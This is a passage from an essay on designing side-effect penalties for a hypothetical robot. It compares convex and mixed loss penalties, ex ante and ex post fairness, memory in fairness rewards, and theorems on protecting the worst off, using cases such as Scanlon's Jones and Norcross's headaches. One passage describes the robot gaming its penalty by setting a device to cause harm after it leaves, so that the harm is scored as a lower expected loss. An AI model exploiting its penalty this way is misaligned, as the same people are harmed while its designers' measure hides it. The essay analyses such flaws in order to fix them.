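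The evidence about groups of people comes from outside reinforcement learning. Cousins trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and measured its prediction loss for each of five racial groups. White people made up 85% of the data, and with p = 1 the classifier did poorly on small and marginalised groups. As p rose towards 32, its loss on the training data generally grew for white and Asian people and fell for the others. The loss fell most at first for Black people, who made up almost 10% of the data, and fell sharply at higher values of p for Native Americans, who made up about 1%.

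A convex penalty should produce this kind of redistribution. But the higher exponents also made the classifier overfit small groups, so part of the improvement disappeared on new data. A robot could have the same problem if its penalty depends heavily on one resident whose value function it has estimated from very little data.

### When thin harm becomes cheap

Squaring makes large losses count for more, but it makes losses below 1 count for less. Suppose the robot can either make one person lose 4 or make 1,000 people lose 0.1 each. The squared penalty is 16 for the single loss and 1,000 · 0.01 = 10 for the thousand small ones, so the robot harms the thousand, even though the total loss is then 100 instead of 4.

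If n people share a total loss of T equally, the squared penalty is T² / n. For a total loss of 100, the penalty is 10 when 1,000 people share it, 0.1 when 100,000 people do and 0.001 when 10 million do. The robot can bring the penalty for any total loss close to zero by spreading the loss over enough people. The same is true if the penalty raises each person's loss to any other power above 1, because the slope of such a penalty is zero at zero loss.

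The next table gives the number of people losing 0.1 each whose combined penalty equals that of one person losing 4.

| Exponent p | Number of people | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 253 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| only the largest loss counts | no number is enough | no limit |

Part of this effect may be welcome. If a hum makes 1,000 residents lose 0.01 each, squaring the losses reduces the total penalty from 10 to 0.1, so the robot no longer abandons a job worth 9 because of the hum. Many people would also agree that sparing one person a serious loss justifies some extra nuisance for others.

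But the penalty for thinly spread harm stays small even when nobody faces a serious loss. At β = 1, the robot would take a total of 100 units of value from 10 million people to gain 0.02 of task reward, the amount the box carrier gained by breaking the vase. A convex penalty therefore permits the careless damage that side-effect penalties should prevent, as long as the robot spreads it widely enough.

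The problem gets worse with several robots. Suppose 1,000 robots each produce the same hum, and each robot's reference state is the building without that robot. Every resident now loses 10, as much as the single victim in option B. Yet each robot's penalty is only 0.1, so the penalties total 100. If one robot caused all this harm, its penalty would be 1,000 · 10² = 100,000. The plain sum gives 10,000 in both cases.

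### Adding the plain sum back

One reply is to keep the plain sum and add a convex part to it:

f(L) = L + c · L²

The number c sets the weight of the convex part. The penalty for a small loss is at least as large as it was under the plain sum, and the penalty for a large loss is larger. With c = 1, the penalty is 110 for making 1,000 people lose 0.1 each and 20 for making one person lose 4, so the robot harms the one person.

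The mixed penalty still solves the noise problem, even with a small c. With c = 0.01, the penalty is 10.1 for option A and about 10.9 for option C. If the robot can divide the noise freely, resident 1 loses about 1.5, and the total loss is just under 9.99.

A designer can choose c by deciding what the exchange rate should be, which is now (1 + 2c · L_a) / (1 + 2c · L_b). Between a person who has lost 10 and one who has lost nothing, the rate is 1.2 for c = 0.01, 3 for c = 0.1 and 21 for c = 1. It would be infinite if the penalty used squares alone. The next table shows the largest loss to one person that the robot would accept to spare 1,000 people a loss of 0.1 each.

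| Penalty for each loss | Largest loss to one person |
|---|---|
| L | 100 |
| L + 0.01 · L² | 61.8 |
| L + 0.1 · L² | 27.2 |
| L + L² | 10 |
| e^L − 1 | 4.7 |
| L² | 3.2 |

The exponential belongs in this table because it is also a mixture: e^L − 1 = L + L²/2 + L³/6 + .... Both the exponential and the quadratic mixture violate Cousins's condition that a common change of scale should not affect the ranking. The linear and convex parts of the quadratic mixture are equal at a loss of 1/c, so the designer has to decide how large a loss should be before the convex part outweighs the linear one.

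Smith and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in their workshop paper. The rule adds a linear term to the exponential, so the penalty for a loss of L is L + e^L − 1. During learning, it scored higher than SFELLA with doors (8.63 vs. 4.31) and unbreakable bottles (29.55 vs. 27.44), but much lower with breakable bottles (0.56 vs. 5.57) and in Sokoban (−14.97 vs. 11.06). These worlds again have only one safety objective, so the scores do not measure how well a mixture would protect one bystander among many.

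It also matters whether the linear part is an average or a sum. The utilitarian-maximin rule, which Cousins discusses, combines the average loss with the largest loss. With weights of 0.9 on the average and 0.1 on the largest loss, in a population of 1,001, the penalty is about 0.10 for the thousand small losses and about 0.40 for the single loss of 4. The robot again harms the thousand, because averaging divides each person's loss by the size of the population. If the sum replaces the average, the penalties become about 90 and 4, and the robot spares the thousand.

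Mixing in a true sum ensures that harm spread thinly over many people still adds to the penalty, but it brings back part of the original problem. With c = 1, the robot would let one resident lose almost 10 to spare 1,000 people a barely noticeable loss of 0.1 each. A larger c lowers that limit for a crowd of 1,000, but for any c, tiny losses to a large enough crowd outweigh any loss to one person.

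## Harm by chance and harm repeated over time

When the robot draws lots to decide which door gets all the noise, one resident will lose 10, but each resident's expected loss before the draw is 1. If the designer squares losses, the penalty for this draw depends on whether the designer squares them before or after averaging over the possible results.

On the before-the-draw view, the designer squares each resident's expected loss and adds the squares:

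f(E[L_1]) + … + f(E[L_n])

On the after-the-draw view, the designer squares the actual losses in each possible result, adds them, and then averages over the results:

E[f(L_1) + … + f(L_n)]

| Option | Plain sum | Squares, before the draw | Squares, after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten residents lose 1 each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Draw: the lot picks one resident, who loses 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
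| B: resident 1 loses 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The order doesn't affect the plain sum. With squared losses, the two views differ by the sum of the variances of the residents' losses. In the draw, each of the ten residents' losses has a variance of 9, so the difference is 90.

Economists call the two views ex ante and ex post, and reinforcement learning researchers call them the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. The same choice arises for a rule that counts only the largest loss. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes the largest expected loss from the expected largest loss. For the draw, the first is 1 and the second is 10.

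### Diamond's lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a choice of this kind to argue against Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to the only available kidney. A planner can give it to the first patient or toss a coin. The outcome is equally good whoever gets the kidney, so a planner who follows expected utility has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. If he was right, the theorem's first premise, that society's ranking of gambles should follow expected utility, is false.

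In the building, the draw is better than option B on Diamond's view. The before-the-draw penalty gives the same ranking, with 10 for the draw and 100 for option B. The plain sum and the after-the-draw penalty give the robot no reason to hold a draw, since one resident has an equally bad night either way.

Harsanyi replied that giving moral value to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies. Other defenders of expected utility accept that a draw is fairer, but count the unfairness of choosing without one as part of the harm. Suppose resident 1 loses an extra u when the robot picks that door without a draw. Option C then has a total loss of 9.9 + u, while a draw among all ten doors has an expected total of 9.99. If u is above 0.09, even a robot that minimizes a plain sum draws lots. This reply works only if the designer puts u into the value function, and a reward of −1 per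 step doesn't include it.

The before-the-draw view can also keep the robot from ever starting work. Suppose the lot picks resident 4. If the robot then recalculates, going ahead means a certain loss of 10 for resident 4 and a penalty of 100, while a new draw has a penalty of 10. The robot therefore draws again, and does the same after every draw. To prevent this, the designer has to evaluate the robot's whole policy from the start of the night and hold the robot to it, or have the robot record that the draw has taken place.

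### Fair on average or fair every time

Researchers who study fairness in reinforcement learning disagree about whether to average returns over possible runs before or after calculating welfare. Many of them use Nash welfare, which multiplies people's returns together and is therefore zero if anyone gets nothing. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that gives 1 to one of two users at random with a policy that gives each user slightly less than 0.5. Averaging the returns first gives the random policy the higher Nash welfare, although one user gets nothing in every run. Fan and colleagues instead calculate welfare for each run before averaging, to rule out policies that are unfair in every run.

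*Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, makes the same choice. Its example is a group of power plants that has to supply every neighbourhood well each day, not just on average over many days. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when generative AI tools should ask users for more information, also measures welfare over realised outcomes.

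Siddique and colleagues instead argue that an agent should optimise the welfare of expected returns. They say that optimising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the two objectives give different answers, not which answer is fairer.

An example in *AETDICE* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. The example's reported values fit an agent that can give two people 9 and 1, 1 and 9, or 4 and 4.

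| Rule | Best policy | Result for the two people |
|---|---|---|
| plain sum | either unequal option | 9 and 1, or 1 and 9 |
| Nash welfare, before the draw | a coin toss between the unequal options | 5 each on average |
| Nash welfare, after the draw | the equal option | 4 each |

The after-the-draw view can reject an option that everyone prefers before the draw. In an example by Chouaki and colleagues, one action leads to returns of (5, 2) or (3, 4), and another leads to (8, 0) or (1, 7), with equal probability in each case. The second action has the higher expected return for both objectives, 4.5 against 4 and 3.5 against 3. But its expected Nash welfare is only 3.5, compared with 11 for the first, so the agent chooses the first. In the building, squaring after the draw makes the robot reject a draw with a loss of 9.9, even though all ten residents prefer it to option A. Squaring before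 the draw gives a penalty of 10 · 0.99², or about 9.8, so the robot holds the draw.

Whether the exponent should come before or after the draw depends partly on why the designer uses it. If it corrects a poor measure of harm, it should come after the draw, because the resident at the chosen door hears all 10 units. If it gives priority to people who lose more, the designer can apply it either to the harm people actually suffer or to the risks they face.

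The designer can therefore apply the two parts of an exponent at different steps. Suppose the designer corrects the noise with exponent 1.36, averages over the draw, and then applies a priority exponent of 1.47 to each resident's expected harm. The penalty is 10 for option A, about 34 for the draw and about 100 for option B. This ranking seems to me the most reasonable of those considered here, since it favors spreading the noise over assigning it by a fair draw, and a fair draw over singling out resident 1.

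### The same door every night

Averaging over nights raises the same issue as averaging over chances. Suppose the robot's job makes 1 unit of noise at one door each night for ten nights. The robot can go to resident 1's door every night or visit each of ten doors once. Squaring each night's loss and summing the squares gives a penalty of 10 either way. Squaring each resident's total loss before summing gives 100 if the robot stays at one door and 10 if it rotates.

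To rotate, the robot needs a record of where it has already been. The value function V_i doesn't provide one, because it covers only future rewards. Last week's noise doesn't lower resident 1's value tonight unless its effects last, so the robot treats the resident with nine bad nights the same as a neighbour with none.

A rule is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, and non-Markovian if it also depends on how the world got there. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that fairness over time is often non-Markovian. In its example, two countries are each to receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan supplies country A for the first two months and country B for the last two. The other sends 10,000 doses to each country every month. The final totals are equal, but country B waits two months for its first doses under the first plan.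 The designer therefore has to decide how often to check the totals. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues distinguish fairness at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen events such as every millionth dose.

Over 100 nights in the building, the robot could visit each door for ten nights in a row or change doors every night. Either way, everyone ends with a total of 10, so a penalty based on the final totals is the same. After the first ten nights, though, the sum of squared totals is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

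A complete record of the past can also be unfair. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes someone who joins after another person has been receiving benefits alone for ten steps. An agent with a perfect memory then favours the newcomer until their totals are equal. When the agent distributes burdens instead, the newcomer suffers. If a new resident moves in when everyone else has a total of 10, the robot makes its noise at the new resident's door for ten nights in a row.

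They propose a memory that fades. At each step, the agent multiplies the old total by a factor γ_p between 0 and 1 and adds the new amount:

Z_i(now) = γ_p · Z_i(before) + new amount

With γ_p = 0.9, a night's noise counts for half as much after about 6.6 nights. If the robot has been rotating among the ten doors and always goes to the door with the lowest remembered total, the new resident gets two of the first ten noisy nights instead of all ten. Fading suits a nuisance that people get over, but it would be a poor rule for lasting harm, because a robot that injured someone a year ago would treat that person almost as if it had never injured them.

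### Why ordinary rewards no longer work

Standard reinforcement learning relies on rewards that add up over time. An agent can work out the best action in a state from the immediate reward and the value of the next state, without knowing what happened earlier. Squaring a resident's total loss breaks this, because the penalty for each further unit of loss then depends on how much the resident has already lost.

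For the after-the-draw view, memory solves the problem. If a resident's total so far is k, another unit of noise raises its square by

(k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1

A robot whose state includes the totals can receive this amount as a penalty each night. Ten nights at the same door bring penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which add up to 100. Each penalty depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so standard methods apply if γ = 1. Kumar and Yeoh use a fairness reward of this form, equal to the change in the welfare function since the last step.

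An agent without memory can achieve much lower Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues construct a case in which one of n people, chosen at random, receives a unit, and the agent must then give a unit to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who received the first unit leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. An agent that ignores the past picks the right person only one time in n, so with ten people its expected Nash welfare is at most 0.1.

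Adding memory to the state is not enough for the before-the-draw view, because a function of expected losses depends on the policy as a whole. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several expected returns only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. They describe this as a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. The result still applies after the designer has added memory. A designer who already knew the best policy could often write a reward that leads to it, but the robot is trained in order to find that policy.

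*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent repeatedly chooses between giving 1 to the first of two people and giving 1 to the second, and aims to maximise the lower of their two expected returns. The best fixed policy is to choose each action half the time. But policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves a policy using the values of the previous one, never finds this policy when γ is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always favours the first person has values of 10 and 0. The next update is calculated as if the first person will still receive most of that 10, so the method switches entirely to the second person. In the following round it switches back for the same reason.

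Squaring each loss L_i only once, in the considerate agent's terminal state, avoids these difficulties. But V_i is an average over what may happen after the robot leaves, so the penalty matches the after-the-draw view for chances that play out while the robot is working and the before-the-draw view for everything later.

A robot can exploit this difference. Suppose it can either pick a door at random and make the noise itself, or set a device to do both after the robot has finished. The residents face the same risk either way. If the robot makes the noise itself, the penalty is 100. If it sets the device, each resident's expected loss is 1 and the penalty is 10, so the robot sets the device. To remove this incentive, the designer needs a forecast of how likely each size of loss is for each resident, not just the expected loss, so that the penalty can average the squared losses.

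### What learning agents have managed so far

Both views now have learning methods with some guarantees. For the before-the-draw view, Cousins and colleagues designed a learner called E4. With high probability, it takes only a limited number of exploratory actions, and when it isn't exploring, it proposes policies close to the best one for the chosen welfare function. This holds even if an adversary moves the agent to a new state or changes the welfare function along the way.

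The after-the-draw view is harder to optimize for. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when actions have no random effects. The problem includes dividing indivisible items fairly, which is already that hard. They note that efficient methods do exist for maximizing the Nash welfare of expected returns in small environments.

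Their own method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a separate estimate of each person's future return. It adds each estimate to what that person has already received, then chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates always converge, but the resulting policy is not necessarily the best one. In two simulated worlds, one with a taxi serving several routes and one with three kinds of resource to collect, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum the researchers could find. In the taxi world, maximizing the weighted sum delivered the most passengers in total but neglected the harder routes, and no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route.

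Tracking each resident's total takes more memory as the number of nights grows. With ten residents and one unit of noise a night, there are about 4.3 trillion possible lists of totals after 100 nights. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track people's standing exactly only under strict conditions, which a total that can grow forever doesn't meet. To learn more from each experience, they have the learner work out what would have happened with different past totals. These imagined experiences are accurate because the totals don't affect how the world responds. In a simulated shop that gives one doughnut at a time to one of five customers, a learner using this method outperformed the other learners with memory.

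Kumar and Yeoh tested the effect of longer runs. Their agent distributed two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom always valued the items highly. With full totals, it learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an agent with no memory, whereas agents with fading memories still shared fairly after the same amount of training. The full totals were raw sums, which become very large in long runs. Running averages would have stayed small, but the agent would also have needed to track the number of steps.

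In the delivery experiments of Chouaki and colleagues, groups of two or three agents that kept track of past deliveries reached about 90% of the best possible result for the worst-served type of household. Two simpler methods reached about the same level but took longer. Neither optimised the welfare of expected returns, so the experiment doesn't show that the after-the-draw view leads to fairer results. All of these experiments also involve sharing out benefits, and it is untested whether the same methods would stop a robot from returning to one resident's door.

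### Changing the probabilities instead of the losses

A designer can also leave the losses as they are and transform their probabilities. Beckers and colleagues define a person's weighted expected harm as

w(P_1) · H_1 + w(P_2) · H_2 + …

where P_1, P_2 and so on are the probabilities of the possible circumstances, H_1, H_2 and so on are the harms to that person in each of them, and w is a weighting function. If w(P) = P, this is ordinary expected harm. The idea of applying such weights across a population comes from Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, who used it to explain policies that expected totals alone cannot. They chose a function that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, as people often do.

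This rule doesn't help resident 1 in the original noise problem. Every loss there is certain, and w(1) = 1, so the robot still chooses option C.

When losses are uncertain, the effect depends on the shape of w. Beckers and colleagues cite research showing that people find it especially troubling to place all the risk on one victim, but a w that raises small probabilities can favour doing this. Suppose w treats a probability of 0.1 as 0.17 and a probability of 0.5 as 0.45.

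| Who may lose 10 | Probability for each | Expected harm | Weighted expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| resident 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| one of two residents | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| one of ten residents | 0.1 | 10 | 17 |

A robot that minimises weighted harm would choose a coin toss between two residents over singling out resident 1, but it would single out resident 1 rather than draw lots among all ten. For the robot to favour the draw among ten, w has to reduce small probabilities. If w(P) = P², the weighted harms in the three rows are 10, 5 and 1. When every possible loss has the same size, this weighting is the same as squaring each resident's expected loss, as calculated before the draw.

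The result can also depend on how finely the designer describes the circumstances. Suppose w(0.05) = 0.11. If the designer splits "the lot picks resident 4" into a rainy and a dry version, each with probability 0.05, their combined weight is 0.22 instead of 0.17, although resident 4 faces the same risk.

Lowering small probabilities has a more serious drawback, as Beckers and colleagues' example of a driverless car shows. Driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A trip at the limit has a utility of 1, a slower trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. By their definition, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car should slow down. Most people prefer to drive at the limit, and the weighted rule reproduces this preference if w sets the probability of a crash to zero.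 Over ten million trips, however, driving at the limit would kill about five more people, and the weighted harm would include none of these deaths.

Giving small probabilities extra weight can also lead to more deaths. The paper cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who observed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that deaths rose significantly as a result. Weighted expected harm may predict which risks people will object to, but a robot that minimises it can harm more people.

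## When many tiny losses outweigh one large loss

However steep a penalty is, enough tiny losses can outweigh one large loss. Suppose the robot has to make either one person lose X or n people lose x each, where x is much smaller than X and the task reward is the same. A penalty that applies a function f to each loss and adds the results makes the robot choose the one large loss as soon as

n · f(x) > f(X), or n > f(X) / f(x)

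Some n always satisfies this if f(X) is finite and f(x) is above zero. Making f steeper only raises the n required. The table shows how many small losses have the same combined penalty as one loss of 10.

| Penalty for each loss | Small losses of 1 | Small losses of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 100 |
| L² | 100 | 10,000 |
| L³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| L + L² | 55 | 1,000 |
| e^L − 1 | about 12,800 | about 209,000 |

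With squared losses, the robot would make one resident lose 10 to spare 101 people a loss of 1 each, because the first penalty is 100 and the second totals 101. Any view that gives the worst off only finite priority has the same feature: trivial benefits to enough well-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to the person who is worst off. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this questionable in their paper on priority for the worst off.

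### Jones and the World Cup

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2023) quotes the best-known case against such trades, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him requires switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, whether one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

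Suppose Jones loses 10 by waiting and each viewer loses 0.01 by missing fifteen minutes. A robot that simply adds up the losses leaves Jones where he is once the audience exceeds 1,000. If it squares each loss before adding, the threshold rises to a million viewers, and if it cubes each loss, to a billion. An exponent of 3 therefore gives Scanlon's answer for all three of his audiences, but no finite exponent gives it for audiences of every size, as his claim requires.

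### Five million headaches

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends adding up small harms. Beckers and colleagues describe the three events that he compares:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think the death is worse than any number of headaches. But they also accept that five million people may each drive to buy headache medicine, even though each drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. This suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. And if a poisonous gas exposed five million people in a city to the same risk, most would think that worse than one death, since about five people would die. Together, these judgments imply that the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risk, and the risk is worse than the death.

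These judgements cannot all be true. Norcross rejects the claim that no number of headaches can be as bad as a death. If the drives are worth the risk, and the risk is worse than one death, then five million headaches are worse than one death.

Additive penalties must also reject one of the three judgements, but which one depends on the penalty. Suppose a headache is a loss of 1 and death is a loss of 100,000.

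| Event | Plain sum | Squares, after the draw | Squares, before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| one death | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| five million headaches | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| five million small risks | 500,000 | 50 billion | 50,000 |

The plain sum gives the same ranking as Norcross's. Squaring after the draw keeps the death worse than the headaches, but makes the drives far worse than either. A robot with this penalty would refuse to let anyone drive to the pharmacy, although each person would be trading a headache for an expected loss of only 0.1. Squaring before the draw allows the drives, but the penalty for five expected deaths among five million people is then a tiny fraction of the penalty for one certain death.

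Beckers and colleagues answer that there is no cycle, because the small risk appears in two forms. People drive every day, so they treat the risk of a crash as practically zero. Poisonous gas is new and frightening, so they give the same probability too much weight. This plausibly explains the judgements, but about five people die in both cases. A robot that copied these weights would count each death from gas several times and ignore the deaths on the road.

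Another suggestion is to treat the person who dies as a small group that suffers disproportionately, and to add a fixed penalty α to the total. The headaches then outweigh the death once there are more than 100,000 + α of them. A large enough α makes the death outweigh the headaches of any particular crowd, but no single α does this for crowds of every size.

### A theorem about protecting the worst off

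A rule that doesn't add losses might seem to avoid the problem. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that it would have to give up something else. Their theorem concerns six conditions on a ranking of outcomes:

- *Protection.* For a badly-off person, some large enough gain is worth a small enough loss to each well-off person, no matter how many well-off people there are.
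- *Aggregation.* For at least one population size, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough.
- *Replication invariance.* If we copy the whole population any number of times, the ranking stays the same.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, that outcome is better.
- *Pigou–Dalton*, in its weak form. Evening out two people's losses makes the outcome no worse.
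- *Transitivity.* If one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

No ranking satisfies all six conditions. If we drop aggregation, any ranking that satisfies the other five must always favour the outcome in which the worst-off person is better off, even when that person gains almost nothing and everyone else loses a lot. Protection leads to this result when combined with the other conditions, although by itself it only compares a large gain with tiny losses.

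Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the proof with levels of benefit, which we can rewrite as losses from a common level of 200. Suppose protection implies that reducing a worst-off person's loss by 3 justifies an extra loss of 1 for each of the best-off people. Of 500 people, 100 lose 200 each and 400 lose nothing. We help the 100 one at a time.

| Number helped | Losses of the 100 badly-off people | Loss of each of the other 400 |
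|---|---|---|
| 0 | all lose 200 | 0 |
| 1 | one loses 197, 99 lose 200 | 1 |
| 2 | two lose 197, 98 lose 200 | 2 |
| 100 | all lose 197 | 100 |

Each step is an improvement by Protection, so by transitivity the last row is better than the first. The last row consists of 100 copies of a group of five in which one person loses 197 and the other four lose 100 each. The first row consists of 100 copies of a group of five in which one person loses 200 and the other four lose nothing. By replication invariance, the ranking must be the same for a single group of five. The conditions therefore imply that it is better for four people to lose 100 each so that the fifth loses 197 instead of 200. Anyone who thinks that four people's losses of 100 outweigh one person's relief of 3 has to reject one of the conditions.

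We can use the Pigou–Dalton principle to make the relief even smaller. Suppose there are 10,000 badly-off people instead of 100. After each step we share the relief of 3 equally among all of them, which the principle allows, so each gains 0.0003. After 100 steps, each badly-off person has gained 0.03 and each of the others has lost 100. By replication invariance, the result again holds for a small group with one badly-off person. We can make the relief as small as we like by using enough copies.

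Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the robot only needs to choose an option, not rank all possible outcomes. If it can choose any of the 101 outcomes from the first step to the last, protection forbids every outcome except the last, because helping one more person is always better. Aggregation and replication invariance forbid the last because the first is available, so the robot has no permissible option.

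Any penalty that adds up f(L) for a finite, rising, convex f satisfies every condition except protection. A rule that minimises the largest loss, and breaks ties by comparing the next largest, satisfies every condition except aggregation.

### How large the crowd has to be

The theorem leaves open whether a weaker kind of aggregation could coexist with protection. Sakamoto (January 2025 version) distinguishes two kinds. *Quantitative aggregation* accepts a small loss to one person if at least a fixed number of people, such as ten, each gain enough. *Ratio aggregation* accepts it if at least a certain share of the population, such as half, gains enough.

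Quantitative aggregation is incompatible with protection and weak Pareto, even without replication invariance or the Pigou–Dalton principle. To see why, suppose there are six badly-off people and 240 well-off people. Protection lets the robot reduce a badly-off person's loss by 3 if each well-off person loses 1 more. Aggregation lets it add 1 to one person's loss if this spares ten others a loss of 5 each.

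1. The robot helps each of the six in turn. Each of them loses 3 less, and each of the 240 loses 6 more.
2. The robot then adds 1 to the loss of each of the six, four times over. Each time, it spares a new group of ten well-off people a loss of 5. After 24 rounds it has reached all 240 of them once.

The six badly-off people are now worse off by 4 − 3 = 1, and the 240 others by 6 − 5 = 1. The designer approved of every step, yet all 246 people have lost something and nobody has gained. A robot that makes many separate decisions by these two principles could cause this outcome.

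Ratio aggregation blocks the second stage, because ten people out of 246 are too few. Sakamoto proves that it is compatible with protection, anonymity, the Pigou–Dalton principle and a stronger form of Pareto, if we give up replication invariance. The proof uses a rule that, rewritten for losses, has the penalty

λ · (sum of all losses above θ, counting only the part above θ) + (1 − λ) · (average loss)

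Here θ is the loss at which protection begins, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. In general, λ has to depend on population size. Suppose λ = 0.5 and θ = 5 in a city of a million people. If one person loses 10, the penalty is about 2.5. If everyone else loses 1 instead, the penalty is about 0.5. It stays near 0.5 in a larger city because the average loss can't exceed 1, so no number of people losing 1 each can outweigh the one person's loss.

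Under this rule, the robot makes nearly a million people lose 4 each to spare one person a loss of 10, because the penalty for harming everyone else in the city is still only about 2. The rule also breaks replication invariance, since copying the population doubles the sum but leaves the average unchanged.

Sakamoto points out another weakness. With λ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0, the rule lets one person's wellbeing fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else's can rise from 100 to 200. The rule stops tiny gains to others from outweighing one person's large loss, but large gains still can. As a possible remedy, Sakamoto suggests a function with an upper bound, so that gains to people who are already well off eventually add almost nothing.

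### How much one person may lose for others' gains

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) calculates how well an upper bound protects people. Ana and Ben start with the same income, and Ben could become infinitely rich at Ana's expense. The measure of protection is how much Ana can lose before the total of their transformed incomes falls.

Suppose Ana and Ben each start with income y and the transform is −1/y, so the total is −2/y. If Ben becomes infinitely rich, his term rises to zero and Ana's may fall to −2/y, so she may lose at most half her income. This transform is the η = 2 case of a family in which η measures inequality aversion. If η is 1 or less, the function has no upper bound and Ana may lose everything. The paper calls this hard to defend, since values of 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work on inequality.

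They also calculate what happens when two other people become infinitely rich. The same steps work for any number of others, and the table shows how much of Ana's income remains.

| Others who become infinitely rich | Ana keeps at η = 2 | Ana keeps at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 9 | 10% | 32% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |

An upper bound limits how much one person can lose to benefit a few others, however much those others gain, but the limit weakens as the number of others grows. Exponential transforms behave similarly, except that Ana may lose a fixed amount of income instead of a fixed share. If she starts with less than that amount, she may lose everything.

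### Protecting a person's last choice

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) applies an exponential transform to people's power instead of their income. Its robot estimates how many different goals each person could achieve, rather than what they want, and tries to keep that number from becoming small for anyone.

I_h is the power of person h, measured in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so two available goals give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single unavoidable outcome gives 0. Goals the person can't reliably achieve count for less. Under the paper's preferred setting, a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits, because the person can choose which coin to toss but not how it lands.

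At any one moment, the robot prefers states in which this sum over all people is small:

2^(−ξ·I_1) + 2^(−ξ·I_2) + … + 2^(−ξ·I_n)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the sum protects people with little power. A person with k reliable goals contributes 1/k^ξ, so losing one of two goals matters much more than losing one of a hundred. This form follows from a list of axioms. One requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged. Another requires either the Pigou–Dalton principle for power or a limit on how much one person may lose for another's gain.

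A corollary states how far the protection goes. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, the limit is three people:

- A person with 1 bit contributes 2^(−2) = 1/4 to the sum, and a person with 0 bits contributes 1. The fall therefore adds 3/4.
- Each person who gains power can reduce the sum by at most 1/4, and would need infinite power to do so.
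- Three people together always reduce it by less than 3/4, so their gains can never make up for the fall.
- Four people can reduce it by almost 1. They reach 3/4 when each of them has 2 bits, and any further gain tips the balance.

Moderate gains can be enough. If four people go from two available goals to five, the sum falls by 4 · (1/4 − 1/25) = 0.84, so the robot would take away a fifth person's last choice to produce those gains.

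Each increase of 1 in ξ roughly doubles the number of people the corollary protects against. At ξ = 33 the number is about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. But the sum then gives almost absolute priority to whoever has the least power. To keep one person from dropping from three goals to two, the robot would reduce about 650,000 others from four goals to three.

The corollary concerns gains to others, so the threshold formula applies when the robot could spare them losses instead. Suppose being trapped leaves Jones with one available goal instead of two, and turning off the transmitter leaves each viewer with 999 instead of 1,000. If we ignore how long these effects last, a robot with ξ = 2 rescues Jones as long as there are fewer than about 374 million viewers. Scanlon's largest audience is well below this number, but a large enough audience would still stop the robot from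 rescuing Jones.

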